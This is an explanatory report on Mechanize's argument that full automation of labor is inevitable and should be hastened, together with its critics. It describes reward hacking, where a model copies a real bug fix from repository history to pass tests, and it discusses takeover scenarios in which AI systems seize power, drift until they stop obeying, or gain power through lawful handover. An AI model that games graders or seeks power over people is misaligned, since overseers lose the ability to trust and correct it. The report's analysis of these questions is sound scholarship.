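# The argument that full automation of labor is inevitable and should be hastened

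## The company, the essay and the terms of the dispute

Full automation of labor is a state of the economy in which machines can do every paid job as well and as cheaply as people can. On October 6, 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the three founders of the San Francisco start-up Mechanize, published an essay titled *The future of AI is already written*. They claimed that AI able to replace human workers entirely will come whatever anyone decides, that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others, and that hastening it is good. They ended by inviting software engineers to apply for a job and "help accelerate the inevitable". The founders therefore have a commercial interest in their conclusion. That is not evidence against it, but it explains why much of the dispute is about what difference a company like theirs makes.

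### The founders and the launch

All three founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies what drives progress in AI and forecasts its economic effects. Dyos (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu co-founded the group in 2022 and that Barnett and Erdil worked there as researchers. Besiroglu, now the chief executive, had earlier been a research scientist at MIT, and both he and Barnett had worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *Software Engineer, Mechanize*, a job listing on Welcome to the Jungle.

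They launched the company on April 17, 2025 with full automation as its declared purpose. In their launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they promised simulated workplaces, tests and training data "that will enable the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by current wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. They predicted that most of AI's value would come from ordinary work and much less from machine "geniuses in a data center". The models of early 2025 could not yet do that work, they said, because they were unreliable, lost track of long material and could not carry out long plans.

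The first public reactions were hostile. Holly Elmore, director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from AI. Dyos reported that others asked whether Epoch AI's research had been contributing to the development of stronger models all along.

As of May 2026, Mechanize's homepage gave a narrower focus than at its launch, automating software engineering, but the same long-term goal of enabling "the automation of all valuable work in the economy". Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement of February 22, also repeats the wording of the launch. The company names its backers, among them Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments firm Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but the homepage gives no sums. An aggregator page, Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize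 News & Updates*, gives unconfirmed figures of 30 to 50 employees and a $9.1 million funding round in April 2026 that valued the company at $500 million.

### What the company sells

Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments to the laboratories that develop the leading AI models. In RL, a model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The environment is the simulated workplace where the attempt happens. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe it as the set of actions open to the model, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with the files and applications that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In its account of what working there is like, Mechanize compares a task to the take-home test an employer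 gives an applicant. Besiroglu drew a comparison with "a very boring video game" when speaking to the New York Times, as The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports.

Fixing a software bug is a good example. The builder of the task takes a repository (a project's code and its recorded history) at a point where the bug is still present and causes some of the project's automatic tests to fail. The model's instruction is to fix the bug. It reads files, edits code and runs programs, much as an engineer would, and the grader then runs the tests. The repair earns credit only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. In the simplest scheme, a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

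The model learns very little from a single score, so the training process has it attempt the same task many times and compares the results. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 2/64, or about 0.03. Each successful attempt is then about 0.97 above the average, and each failed one about 0.03 below it. GRPO, a common training algorithm, rescales these differences and uses them to change the model's weights, so that the steps in the two successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the others slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

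Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks easy enough for the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds at a task about 70 percent of the time, a laboratory might drop it for harder ones.

The grader is the weak point. If the repository still contains its later history, the model may find the real repair there, copy it and pass the tests without solving the problem. Engineers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against it as the most important mark of quality. Even when the model writes its own repair, the tests don't fully measure how good it is, since many repairs can pass and some are much better engineered than others.

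Laboratories pay for this because good tasks are scarce. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent gains of AI coding agents largely to reinforcement learning, and they find that this training is limited by a shortage of large task collections with reliable tests. According to Barber and Denain, a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. By these figures, the computing wasted on a bad task costs more than the task itself, which gives laboratories a commercial reason to prefer careful work on fewer tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that, at a fixed budget, more tasks mean less informative ones.

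The company's hiring fits that view. *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025), an AI News reprint of a report by the technology site TechCrunch, says that Mechanize offered engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments. Barnett described a plan to supply a small number of robust ones, starting with coding. Two unnamed sources in the report said that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mechanize's competitors include other start-ups, older data suppliers and the laboratories' own staff.

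The company says that one engineer spends about a week on an environment that addresses one observed failure of a leading model. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that skills acquired so piecemeal will carry over from repairing bugs to the rest of the work in the economy. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but most other occupations leave only descriptions of the work, so Reed argues that AI companies will have to put their models into real workplaces to get the practice data they lack. Reed admits that part of this is a guess. The Decoder reports that the founders also consider existing environments too poor to teach general skills, and that they propose to build richer ones, with internet access, realistic software and several agents working together. If Reed is right, full automation will take longer and depend more on ordinary businesses, but Reed does not conclude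 that it will never come.

### The terms

The founders wrote of "the full automation of the economy" at the launch and of "virtually all human jobs" in the essay, while much of the press coverage concerns work at a computer. These differences matter because an AI that could do everything an office worker does would still leave plumbing and nursing to people. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that the company's immediate focus was white-collar work, which needs no robots. In this report, full automation includes physical work. It refers to what machines can do at a competitive cost, so people in a fully automated economy could still choose to work, although production would not depend on them.

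AI replaces a worker when it does the whole job without a person, and assists when it makes the person doing the job more productive. Which of these a system does depends on its use as much as its design. The same coding model assists an engineer when it suggests a repair for the engineer to check, and comes closer to replacing the engineer when it takes in the bug report and delivers the finished repair alone. Even then it doesn't replace the engineer completely, because the job consists of many such tasks and of deciding which of them to do. For years technology executives preferred to talk about assistance. The New York Times profile of the founders, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *This AI company wants to take your job*, opens by recalling executives who insisted that they were "augmenting" workers, not automating them. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between the two a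 false one. They grant that AI will assist people in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but expect it to replace them in the long run.

Technological determinism is the view that physical and economic forces set the course of technology and leave little room for human choice. The founders do not use the term in their essay, but they hold a qualified version of the view. They write that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilization "to a first approximation". They accept that governments can delay a technology or regulate its use, but deny that anyone can forgo a sufficiently valuable one for good.

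Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that full automation would arrive in 2050 without Mechanize and in 2049 with it. The company would then have hastened full automation, meaning that it brought the date forward by a year without changing whether automation arrives. Now suppose that, without Mechanize, another supplier would have sold the laboratories equally good environments at the same time. Full automation would then arrive in 2050 with or without Mechanize, so the company would have no counterfactual impact on the date, however much its products contributed.

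Neither calculation shows whether 2049 is better than 2050. A reader has to answer three separate questions: whether full automation is inevitable, whether a given company or engineer can change when it happens, and whether sooner is better. Someone who thinks full automation is certain may still want it later, to have more time to prepare. Others may want it soon but doubt that joining a start-up would speed it up.

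### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"Inevitable" can mean that full automation will happen at some point. Barnett and colleagues make this claim when they write that "we will eventually see the automation of virtually all human jobs". The claim has no deadline, so it is consistent with a delay of a century, and no failed forecast could refute it. Defending it requires showing that nothing will hold the technology off forever, which is a lot to show, but doesn't require showing anything about the coming decades. People who want to slow AI down can accept the claim without contradiction.

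It can also mean that full automation will happen soon. The founders assert that technologies "routinely emerge soon after they become possible", which leaves open when full automation will become possible. Their estimates in years are fairly cautious, and they differ even though all three founders agree that the outcome is certain. According to The Decoder, Barnett expected AI agents capable of any computer-based job in 10 to 20 years, and Besiroglu and Erdil in 20 to 30. The founders also cannot hold that the date is fixed, because their invitation to engineers to hasten automation would then make no sense.

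In its strongest sense, the claim is that full automation will happen in one particular way. The founders come close to saying this when they write that much the same technologies will appear, in much the same sequence and "in roughly the same way", whatever people choose now. Read strictly, that would cover which occupations machines take over first, whether safeguards arrive before or after the systems that need them, and perhaps who owns the machines. But the founders also acknowledge that writing, which arose independently in several civilizations, appeared on clay tablets in Mesopotamia and on bamboo strips in China, so the strength of their claim depends on how much variation "roughly" allows. Evidence that societies keep arriving at the same inventions supports the claim that full automation will come eventually, and it may support the claim that it will come quickly once the conditions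 exist. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the order of automation, its safeguards and who owns the machines are already settled.

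## The argument for hastening full automation

In Barnett and colleagues' view of history, humanity is like a stream running down into a valley. They reject the popular picture of humanity as a ship's captain who charts a course, steers around storms and chooses the port. People who ban one technology or push hard for another can hold the water back for a time, they argue, but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor.

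The image of water flowing to a valley floor leaves out how the water arrives, which would matter a great deal to anyone living there, since it could come as a flood or as a gentle current.

### The argument step by step

The strongest form of the argument begins with the order in which inventions appear. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as a telescope needs ground lenses and electric lighting needs a way to generate electricity. Once those earlier inventions exist, someone soon makes the next one. The founders call this order of dependence the tech tree and hold that people discover it rather than design it. A society can do without a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that gives every adopter a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI gives such an advantage in nearly every trade at once, because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would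 fall far behind. A country also could not stop at AI that helps people work, because workers' time limits how much that kind of AI can do, while factories could make any number of machines that need no worker.

The founders also think people should welcome the result. They expect enormous wealth, and medical cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now living. They also see a possible end to chronic pain, better minds and a greater capacity for joy. If all this is coming anyway, holding it back protects nobody from it and only delays the benefits, and some people will die before they arrive.

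In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, in an order that nobody chose, and someone makes it soon after it becomes possible.
2. When a technology gives its adopters quick, overwhelming advantages, attempts to forgo it fail, though they may delay it.
3. AI that replaces workers gives such advantages, and in the long run it will outcompete AI that assists them.
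4. So full automation will come, whatever anyone decides.
5. The benefits of full automation far exceed its costs.
6. So people should hasten it.

The founders spend most of the essay on the first three steps, which are claims about history and economics, and give step 5 two paragraphs.

Yet step 4 alone supports neither hastening nor delay. Death is certain, but that is no reason to die sooner. If a cure for malaria were just as certain, most people would want it next year rather than next century. The conclusion therefore depends on step 5, which falls a little short because it compares a fully automated world with the present one. To justify hastening, the founders need to compare full automation arriving early with it arriving late.

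Barnett put step 5 bluntly to the New York Times, saying that if society as a whole becomes much wealthier, "that just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*, a hostile commentary on the interview, grants that an automated economy would be good, provided the people who now do the worst jobs end up better off. It doubts that a start-up answerable to investors can put those people first. Barnett's remark is about total wealth, so it does not meet the commentary's condition.

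The claim that full automation is inevitable answers those who would rather it never happened, since it implies that they don't have that option. It also gives builders a reason to feel less guilty. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, reads the essay as an argument that people who accelerate harmful technologies are not at fault. But if full automation would have come without Mechanize, the company is neither to blame for it nor responsible for the cures it brings. Mechanize can take credit only for bringing the cures sooner, and it must then also answer for any harm caused by hastening automation.

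### What the essay leaves unsaid

To get from "full automation is good" to "help us hasten it", the founders need three more premises, which the essay doesn't defend.

The founders need their own work to bring the date forward, and step 1 makes that harder to defend, because the sooner inventions follow from their preconditions, the less anyone can hasten them. The founders infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If that gap is typical, even the most eager developer could have had the model only about two years earlier, unless it had also sped up the supply of chips.

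The founders also need their work to change when full automation arrives without changing how it arrives. If faster automation meant weaker safeguards or fewer owners, they would be hastening a worse version of what they praise. Their reasons for discounting this risk are clearest in an interview that Besiroglu and Erdil gave in April 2025 to Patel, one of their investors. Erdil argued that a society's values depend much more on its technology and economy than on what individuals did centuries before. He said slavery ended mainly because industrial economies had less use for it. Patel objected that British campaigners had persuaded an empire to suppress slavery, and that ancient Rome had a sophisticated economy and many slaves. Erdil answered that Russia freed its serfs without British pressure.

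Besiroglu borrowed a question from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked what someone in the 1500s, knowing only what people knew then, could have done to make today's world predictably better. Besiroglu thinks people today are in a worse position than that person because far more change lies ahead of them. Both founders conclude that people should concentrate on the near term. Their reason is that nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the distant future, and they don't think that future is worth less.

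But Erdil qualified this view. He accepted that languages and religions depend on historical accident, and he found it plausible that training AI on bad values now could affect some parts of the future. When Patel said that he wanted to prevent a future full of suffering digital workers, Erdil told him not to give up. He suggested training present systems to care about happiness and building the political capacity to step in later. Those are choices about how automation arrives, and they take time. So the founders' position is that such choices matter less than people think. This is much easier to defend than the claim that they don't matter, but it leaves some value in waiting.

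The remaining premise is that waiting gains too little to justify the delay. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend something close to this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds that humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligent AI safe, because a failed try would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* answers that engineers made cars and planes safer by putting successive versions into use and fixing what went wrong, and that language models became far more controllable in the same way from GPT-1 to GPT-5. It also argues that AI will not jump from harmless to all-powerful, but will pass through a middle stage in which people can still notice problems and correct them. It compares this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which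 could not easily take over the world.

If that is right, a pause in which nobody deploys anything would teach people little. But faster isn't necessarily better, because people need time to find and learn from each version's faults before the next one arrives, and a quicker schedule may shorten that time. A commenter who writes as titotal made this point to Barnett in January 2026, arguing that if society learns by adapting to a technology as it spreads, very quick change makes adapting harder.

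That comment appears under Barnett (2026), *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the post in which the founders' side comes closest to stating the missing premise in numbers. Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in those ten years from diseases and aging that faster medical progress might have prevented.

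The break-even point lies between his two cases. If only the eight billion people alive today are counted, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. At Barnett's rate of roughly 100 million deaths for each year of delay, a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. His rate looks too high, since about 60 million people a year die from all causes. Using that figure lowers the break-even point to 0.75 points, and it falls further if AI would prevent only some of those deaths. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, argued that people already know not to smoke, drink or live in isolation but do so anyway, and that better medicine won't change this. He also thought it inconsistent to call the harms of AI unforeseeable and then treat its benefits as guaranteed.

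The same arithmetic explains why Barnett opposes delay so firmly. On these figures, anyone who puts the total risk of extinction below 0.75 percent has to reject even a one-year delay, however much it would reduce that risk. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. His case for hastening automation depends far more on those two estimates than on any claim about the tech tree.

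Guy Raveh, commenting on the same post, suggested another way to gain from waiting, by holding back only the dangerous kinds of AI. He would speed up specialized scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down general language models. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the wider economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they depend on large-scale plants for liquefying helium. He therefore expects much more from general AI workers than from medical software, which is a reason to want full automation and not just better laboratory tools. He admits, however, that what makes these workers useful also makes them risky.

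In *You Better Mechanize*, a long and mostly hostile review of the Patel interview, Zvi thinks that founding the company follows naturally from its founders' beliefs. He puts most weight on their belief that AI far more capable than people will not arrive before about 2045. If they are right, decades of useful automation will come first, and hastening it could make sense, but if such AI is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare for it. Zvi also reports that Besiroglu and Erdil were unsure whether accelerating AI makes a good outcome more or less likely.

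### Peaceful and violent takeover

Barnett's low estimate of the risk depends partly on what he counts as a disaster. Replying to critics of the essay in an online forum, he distinguished two ways people could lose power to AI. In the first, AI systems seize power by force, against people's wishes. He thinks this would be morally bad and is possible but unlikely. In the second, AI systems gain legal rights, people hire them and trade with them, and power passes to them gradually through lawful means. Barnett thinks this would probably be good, or at least neutral, and he hopes his work is helping to bring it about.

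In the same reply, Barnett supports acceleration because faster AI development could bring rapid economic growth and medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives. He doesn't believe a pause would meaningfully lower the probability of a violent takeover, and even if it did, he would accept the risk for the sake of those lives. His own aim goes well beyond the essay, which is about jobs and doesn't cover who should govern.

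A critic had confronted Barnett with a scenario he wrote in 2023. In it, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of the economy's output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hand over real power, keeping only their titles. The AI systems serve them willingly at first, but their values drift, and eventually they stop obeying. Barnett had called this outcome somewhat likely and very bad. He now said it was still his best guess about how things could go wrong, but that "disempowerment" had been a poor word to use for both kinds of takeover.

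The scenario is a problem for the distinction because it begins with a lawful handover of power, and people who have handed over power peacefully may have no means of enforcing the terms later. Another participant asked Barnett about a case in which AI systems break no law but people still cannot feed themselves, for instance because the systems have bought up the farmland. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whoever caused it. He thinks it unlikely because such a rich economy could easily support everyone through dividends, welfare payments, charity and the few jobs that customers prefer a human to do.

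Besiroglu takes a similar view of conflict. He told Patel that parties with clashing aims go to war only if they also misjudge each other's strength or are committed to something they refuse to bargain over. War is wasteful, so AI systems and people would both do better with a settlement. Patel replied that a side may settle because it is hopelessly outmatched, citing the terms Britain imposed on China in the Opium Wars. Besiroglu still thought a peaceful outcome much less worrying, because people would share in a vastly larger economy. His argument gives a good reason to expect little fighting but much less reason to expect generous terms, since what a party gets in a negotiation depends on what it could do if the talks failed, and people whose labor nobody needs could do very little.

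Commercial interest doesn't fully explain these opinions, at least in Barnett's case. In April 2024, a year before Mechanize launched, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most of his readers and less willing to support heavy regulation in his running thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020).

Delay looks far more valuable to those who count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that extinction would forfeit a future of more than 10²³ human lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. Barnett answers that this holds for an asteroid, which might leave nothing behind, but not for AI, because AI systems that destroyed humanity could build their own civilization. He writes that this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but a "catastrophe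 of replacement" rather than the end of intelligent life.

David Denkenberger objected that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now would only postpone the loss of human control, so it would gain people some extra time on Earth and not a whole human future. Denkenberger pointed out that Barnett was treating the eventual loss as certain. If there is a one percent chance that people could keep control for good, and their future would be worth much more than the alternative, the stakes remain astronomical, because one percent of 10²³ lives is more than a hundred billion times the present population.

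The essay argues that machines will inevitably take over every job. But Barnett can dismiss Denkenberger's objection only if it is also practically certain that people will lose control of the future, and none of the essay's first three steps establishes that.

### Others who call it inevitable

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, predicts a more far-reaching outcome than the essay does. Patel interviewed him in September 2025, partly about what the program called "succession to AI". Sutton reasoned that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. He concluded that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humans as they are now, and he encouraged listeners to view this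 positively. His reasoning is about who ends up in charge and includes no reason to prefer that this happen sooner.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that started on social media in 2022, does use inevitability as a reason for haste. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), presents the growth of intelligence as a tendency of physics itself and advises readers to embrace what they cannot stop. The inference resembles the founders', but the values differ. Barnett wants to speed AI up for the sake of people alive today, while the e/acc text treats the growth of intelligence as a good in itself and gives biological humans no special priority.

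The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shares this conclusion but relies much less on inevitability. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he argued that any slowing of AI causes deaths, which he compared to murder. He also listed ideas that hold technology back, including the precautionary principle. If such ideas can slow technology, its course is not settled, and his case has to rest on its benefits alone.

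Other developers agree that powerful AI is coming but draw a different lesson. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its own existence a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that stopping such AI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that developers had to work out how to get it right. He also argued that starting earlier might allow slower and safer progress, because AI could improve very abruptly if the decisive advances come late, when far more computing power is available.

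These companies want careful developers to lead, which makes sense only if who builds the technology affects how it arrives. The Mechanize founders' argument requires this effect to be very small. Both sides expect the technology to come, but they disagree about how much the builder matters, a premise that is unstated in the essay. They also differ in mood. A week after the founders wrote "We should be glad", Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) described AI systems in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* as containing something complex that people can neither fully explain nor predict. Clark called this "inherently very scary".

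## The main opposing views

Critics of the Mechanize essay reject different steps of the founders' argument. Some deny that technology follows a fixed course. Others accept that it does, and even that it leads to full automation, but dispute who will benefit or how fast anyone should proceed.

### Technology can be steered

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago argues that the essay excuses people who speed up harmful technologies. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to give each person an AI model that knows their values and serves only them. Like the founders behind the essay, he has a product to sell, but it belongs to a future that they think will lose out to theirs.

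His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will go to heaven and who to hell. Drago finds two matching ideas in the essay: people have no control over the course of technology, and nobody is to blame for following it. He agrees that technology strongly influences history, but thinks the founders overstate this influence as a law. He also compares people who excuse their actions by citing their incentives to people who say they were following orders. The founders' claim is more qualified than this suggests, and they never discuss blame, so a reader who used the essay as an excuse would have to draw that conclusion themselves.

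Drago accepts part of step 1, that inventions depend on earlier ones. He denies that this settles what comes next, because at any level of technology many inventions are within reach and people choose among them. For example, tools for defending computers could come before tools for attacking them. He says societies often, but not always, arrive at the same inventions. The Aztecs, for instance, knew the wheel but used it only on toys. He also points out that the founders begin with a claim about technology in general and then narrow it to technologies with overwhelming advantages. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because whenever a society declines a technology, the founders can say that its advantage wasn't overwhelming. The founders don't say in advance how to measure such an advantage, though doing so could answer his objection.

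His alternative is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a new biological weapon will become possible in 2040 and a defense against it in 2045, leaving people exposed for five years. If governments delay the weapon by three years and speed up the defense by three, both are still invented, but the defense arrives in 2042, a year before the weapon.

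Nielsen (2024) recounts in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. In the same passage, Bostrom conceded something very close to the founders' step 2. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and he proposed changing the order of inventions partly because he doubted that bans would work. Nielsen thinks he gave up on bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that a technology's commercial potential isn't fixed, because public opposition can make it so expensive to develop that nobody pursues it.

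In 2014 Bostrom called the general claim the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. In writings compiled in *Differential technological development*, he replied to those who conclude that steering technology is futile that even if a technology is certain to arrive, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also remarked that scientists who say it would be futile to cut their funding almost never say it would be futile to increase it.

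Drago's main example is renewable energy, especially solar power. For a long time, he writes, fossil fuels had no good substitute. People who worried about the climate put money and talent into renewables before the technology could compete, and subsidies supported it until it could. Solar power became cheaper through a learning curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall as manufacturers make more of it. Suppose that solar electricity costs 100 and coal power 30, and that each doubling of total solar output cuts its cost by 20 percent. Without a subsidy, nobody buys solar, output never doubles and the cost stays at 100. If a subsidy pays for six doublings, the cost falls to about 26 and buyers no longer need the subsidy, so a temporary policy has permanently changed the outcome.

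Drago says that renewables now provide close to half of all electricity. That looks too high for the world as a whole, where the share is nearer a third, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The founders could answer that energy is their own example of a field with good substitutes, but Drago argues that people had to create this substitute, so the lack of one today doesn't show that there never will be one. The example can't show that AI for assisting workers has as much room to improve relative to AI that replaces them as solar power had relative to coal. Drago expects a very large market for assisting AI, but calls both systems extraordinarily speculative.

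Drago uses the Apollo program as his example of steering technology by government decision. When the United States set out to land people on the moon, the technology didn't exist, and ordinary economic incentives would not have produced it. Drago credits the program with advancing technology by decades and giving the integrated circuit a stable early market. He says that Mechanize dismisses Apollo as useless, and replies that both superpowers saw their rivalry as a struggle for survival.

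Apollo is weaker evidence than solar power. The last astronauts left the moon in 1972, and nobody went back for half a century because moon landings still didn't pay for themselves. Both are also examples of acceleration, so they show that people can bring a chosen technology forward, which the founders' argument also requires, but not that anyone can hold back a profitable one. Drago can accept this, because differential development works by acceleration alone if the safer technology advances enough relative to the riskier one.

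Drago thinks the AI industry itself came about this way. Google published the research behind today's language models when that was not the most profitable choice, and OpenAI's first donors expected no return. He estimates that choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He argues that Mechanize is now making another such choice by speeding up AI that replaces workers before AI that assists them can compete.

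Anyone who wants to steer technology also has to know which technologies are protective. Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree about this even in cases each considers obvious. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, since the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying because it could help people control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. Barnett could describe his work as differential development too, since he expects AI workers to defeat disease. Drago would favor personal models, AI that small groups can run on their own machines, and narrow scientific systems. He admits that steering is hard and that he can't guarantee success.

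### Collective agency can grow

The founders draw their evidence from societies that competed with one another and had few means of planning together. In the forum discussion where Barnett defended the essay, one critic objected that they treat these conditions as permanent. The critic granted that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but saw a trend toward deliberate action on a larger scale. A civilization that could act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. On this view, step 2 may not hold in the future even if it held in the past, because past attempts to forgo powerful technologies failed for lack of institutions that could make everyone comply.

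Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) develop the idea the critic relied on in *The Choice Transition*. They describe history as a series of forces, from physics through biological evolution to culture, each of which gave rise to the next without foresight. People can look ahead, but so far they do it well only on a small or medium scale, such as when planning a vaccination campaign. Deliberate choice would become the dominant force if some person, group or coalition had enough power, understood the distant effects of its actions, cared about them and could coordinate. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think this is very likely to happen eventually, though the world is far from it today.

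Another participant in the forum discussion called the trend wishful thinking and argued that, even if it were real, the change would take 100 or 500 years and so might come too late for AI, which is a problem for the next 10 to 50. The participant also asked what technology for coordination would consist of, and thought it even less feasible than a friendly superintelligence.

*The Choice Transition* offers some answers, which rely on AI. Digital assistants could negotiate for many people at once and bring back finished agreements for approval. Two rivals could share their secrets with AI negotiators and delete the negotiators afterwards. AI inspectors could check whether each side was keeping its promises without revealing anything else they saw. For example, a government might then accept a limit on training powerful models, because it could verify that its rival was obeying the same limit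 and would not have to open its own laboratories to spies.

If such tools work, coordination could improve over decades instead of centuries. Barnett himself once had a similar hope. In his 2023 scenario of a gradual handover to AI, he wrote that people might ask AI to predict the danger and explain how to prevent it. He called this possibility the biggest reason he put the scenario's probability at no more than one half.

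But AI could also make deliberate choice harder. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D warn that competition among AI systems could leave people less room to decide anything, and that automation could concentrate power, since elites would no longer need workers' cooperation. They point out that concentrated power would make coordination easier, so humanity could become more able to choose its course while most people lose their say in the choice. The objection about centuries and decades does not rule out the hope, but the hope now depends on coordination tools arriving before full automation. The critic who raised the hope described this as a race, and another participant thought the people building those tools had almost no chance of winning it.

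### Automation is certain, ownership is not

One reply to the essay accepts nearly all of the founders' history but rejects their conclusion. Its author draws on Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx to argue that the need to produce drives history, whoever is in power. People keep finding better ways to serve the purpose behind each technology, and different societies end up with similar solutions, so full automation will come unless a catastrophe destroys civilization first. People can still decide where to use the machines, how fast to introduce them and for whose benefit. The author argues that most people have little say in those decisions because a few people own the technology.

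Ownership matters even in a much richer economy, because wages can fall while total income rises. Suppose that total income today is 100, of which 60 is wages, and that automation raises the total to 1,000 while the share of wages falls to 3 percent. Wages would then fall to 30, so people who live on wages alone would lose half their income, while income from ownership would rise from 40 to 970.

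In an early 2025 article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Mechanize answers that people will have other income. In a post that Drago also quotes, the company argues that rich people would already have abolished progressive taxes and large welfare budgets if they had the power to. Drago replies that Mechanize is generalizing from favorable cases such as Qatar. In most oil-dependent states, he writes, rulers have had little reason to invest in people whose work they don't need, and ordinary citizens have suffered. The exceptions tend to be places where citizens could credibly threaten the government, and Drago thinks automated repression would remove that threat.

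One participant in the forum discussion thought this gave labor too much importance, since rulers have always needed labor and for most of history treated laborers badly. On this view, ordinary people's position improved when firearms made mass armies worth having, and it will worsen again when AI weapons make those armies useless. The critic who had hoped for better coordination replied that modern armies are already small and could put down much larger uprisings, but that economic power and culture hold them back. Whichever explanation is right, people have a better chance of winning a share in the machines while others still need them as workers or soldiers, so anyone who cares about who owns the machines also has reason to care about how fast automation happens.

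The reply about ownership was addressed to a critic who thinks the future is far less settled. This critic argues that a few people and moments shape history much more than the rest. For example, on September 26, 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Reporting one might have led to nuclear war. The critic believes that history contains many such turning points, and that their effects multiply, making possible futures more and more different from each other.

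The two critics disagree about whether disturbances fade or grow. A stone thrown into the founders' stream makes ripples, but the water still reaches the valley, whereas a small disturbance in the weather can grow until it ruins the forecast. Petrov's decision shows that one person can matter enormously, but the likely alternative was a ruined civilization rather than one with different inventions. Chance explains things that one decision can settle for a long time, such as laws and ownership, better than it explains whether machines ever become able to do the work.

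### Early or late, prepared or unprepared

A person can concede all of these disputed points and still object to hastening automation. Another participant in the forum discussion observed that a car traveling at 60 miles an hour can stop because the driver brakes or because it hits a wall. The car ends at rest either way, but stopping over 50 meters instead of half a meter makes the average force a hundred times smaller. This objection does not challenge the first four steps of the founders' argument.

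The objection holds only if delay is possible, and the founders grant that it is. They play down human cloning as a counterexample because people have refrained from it for only about one generation. But a generation would be a long time for someone who wants to prepare for AI.

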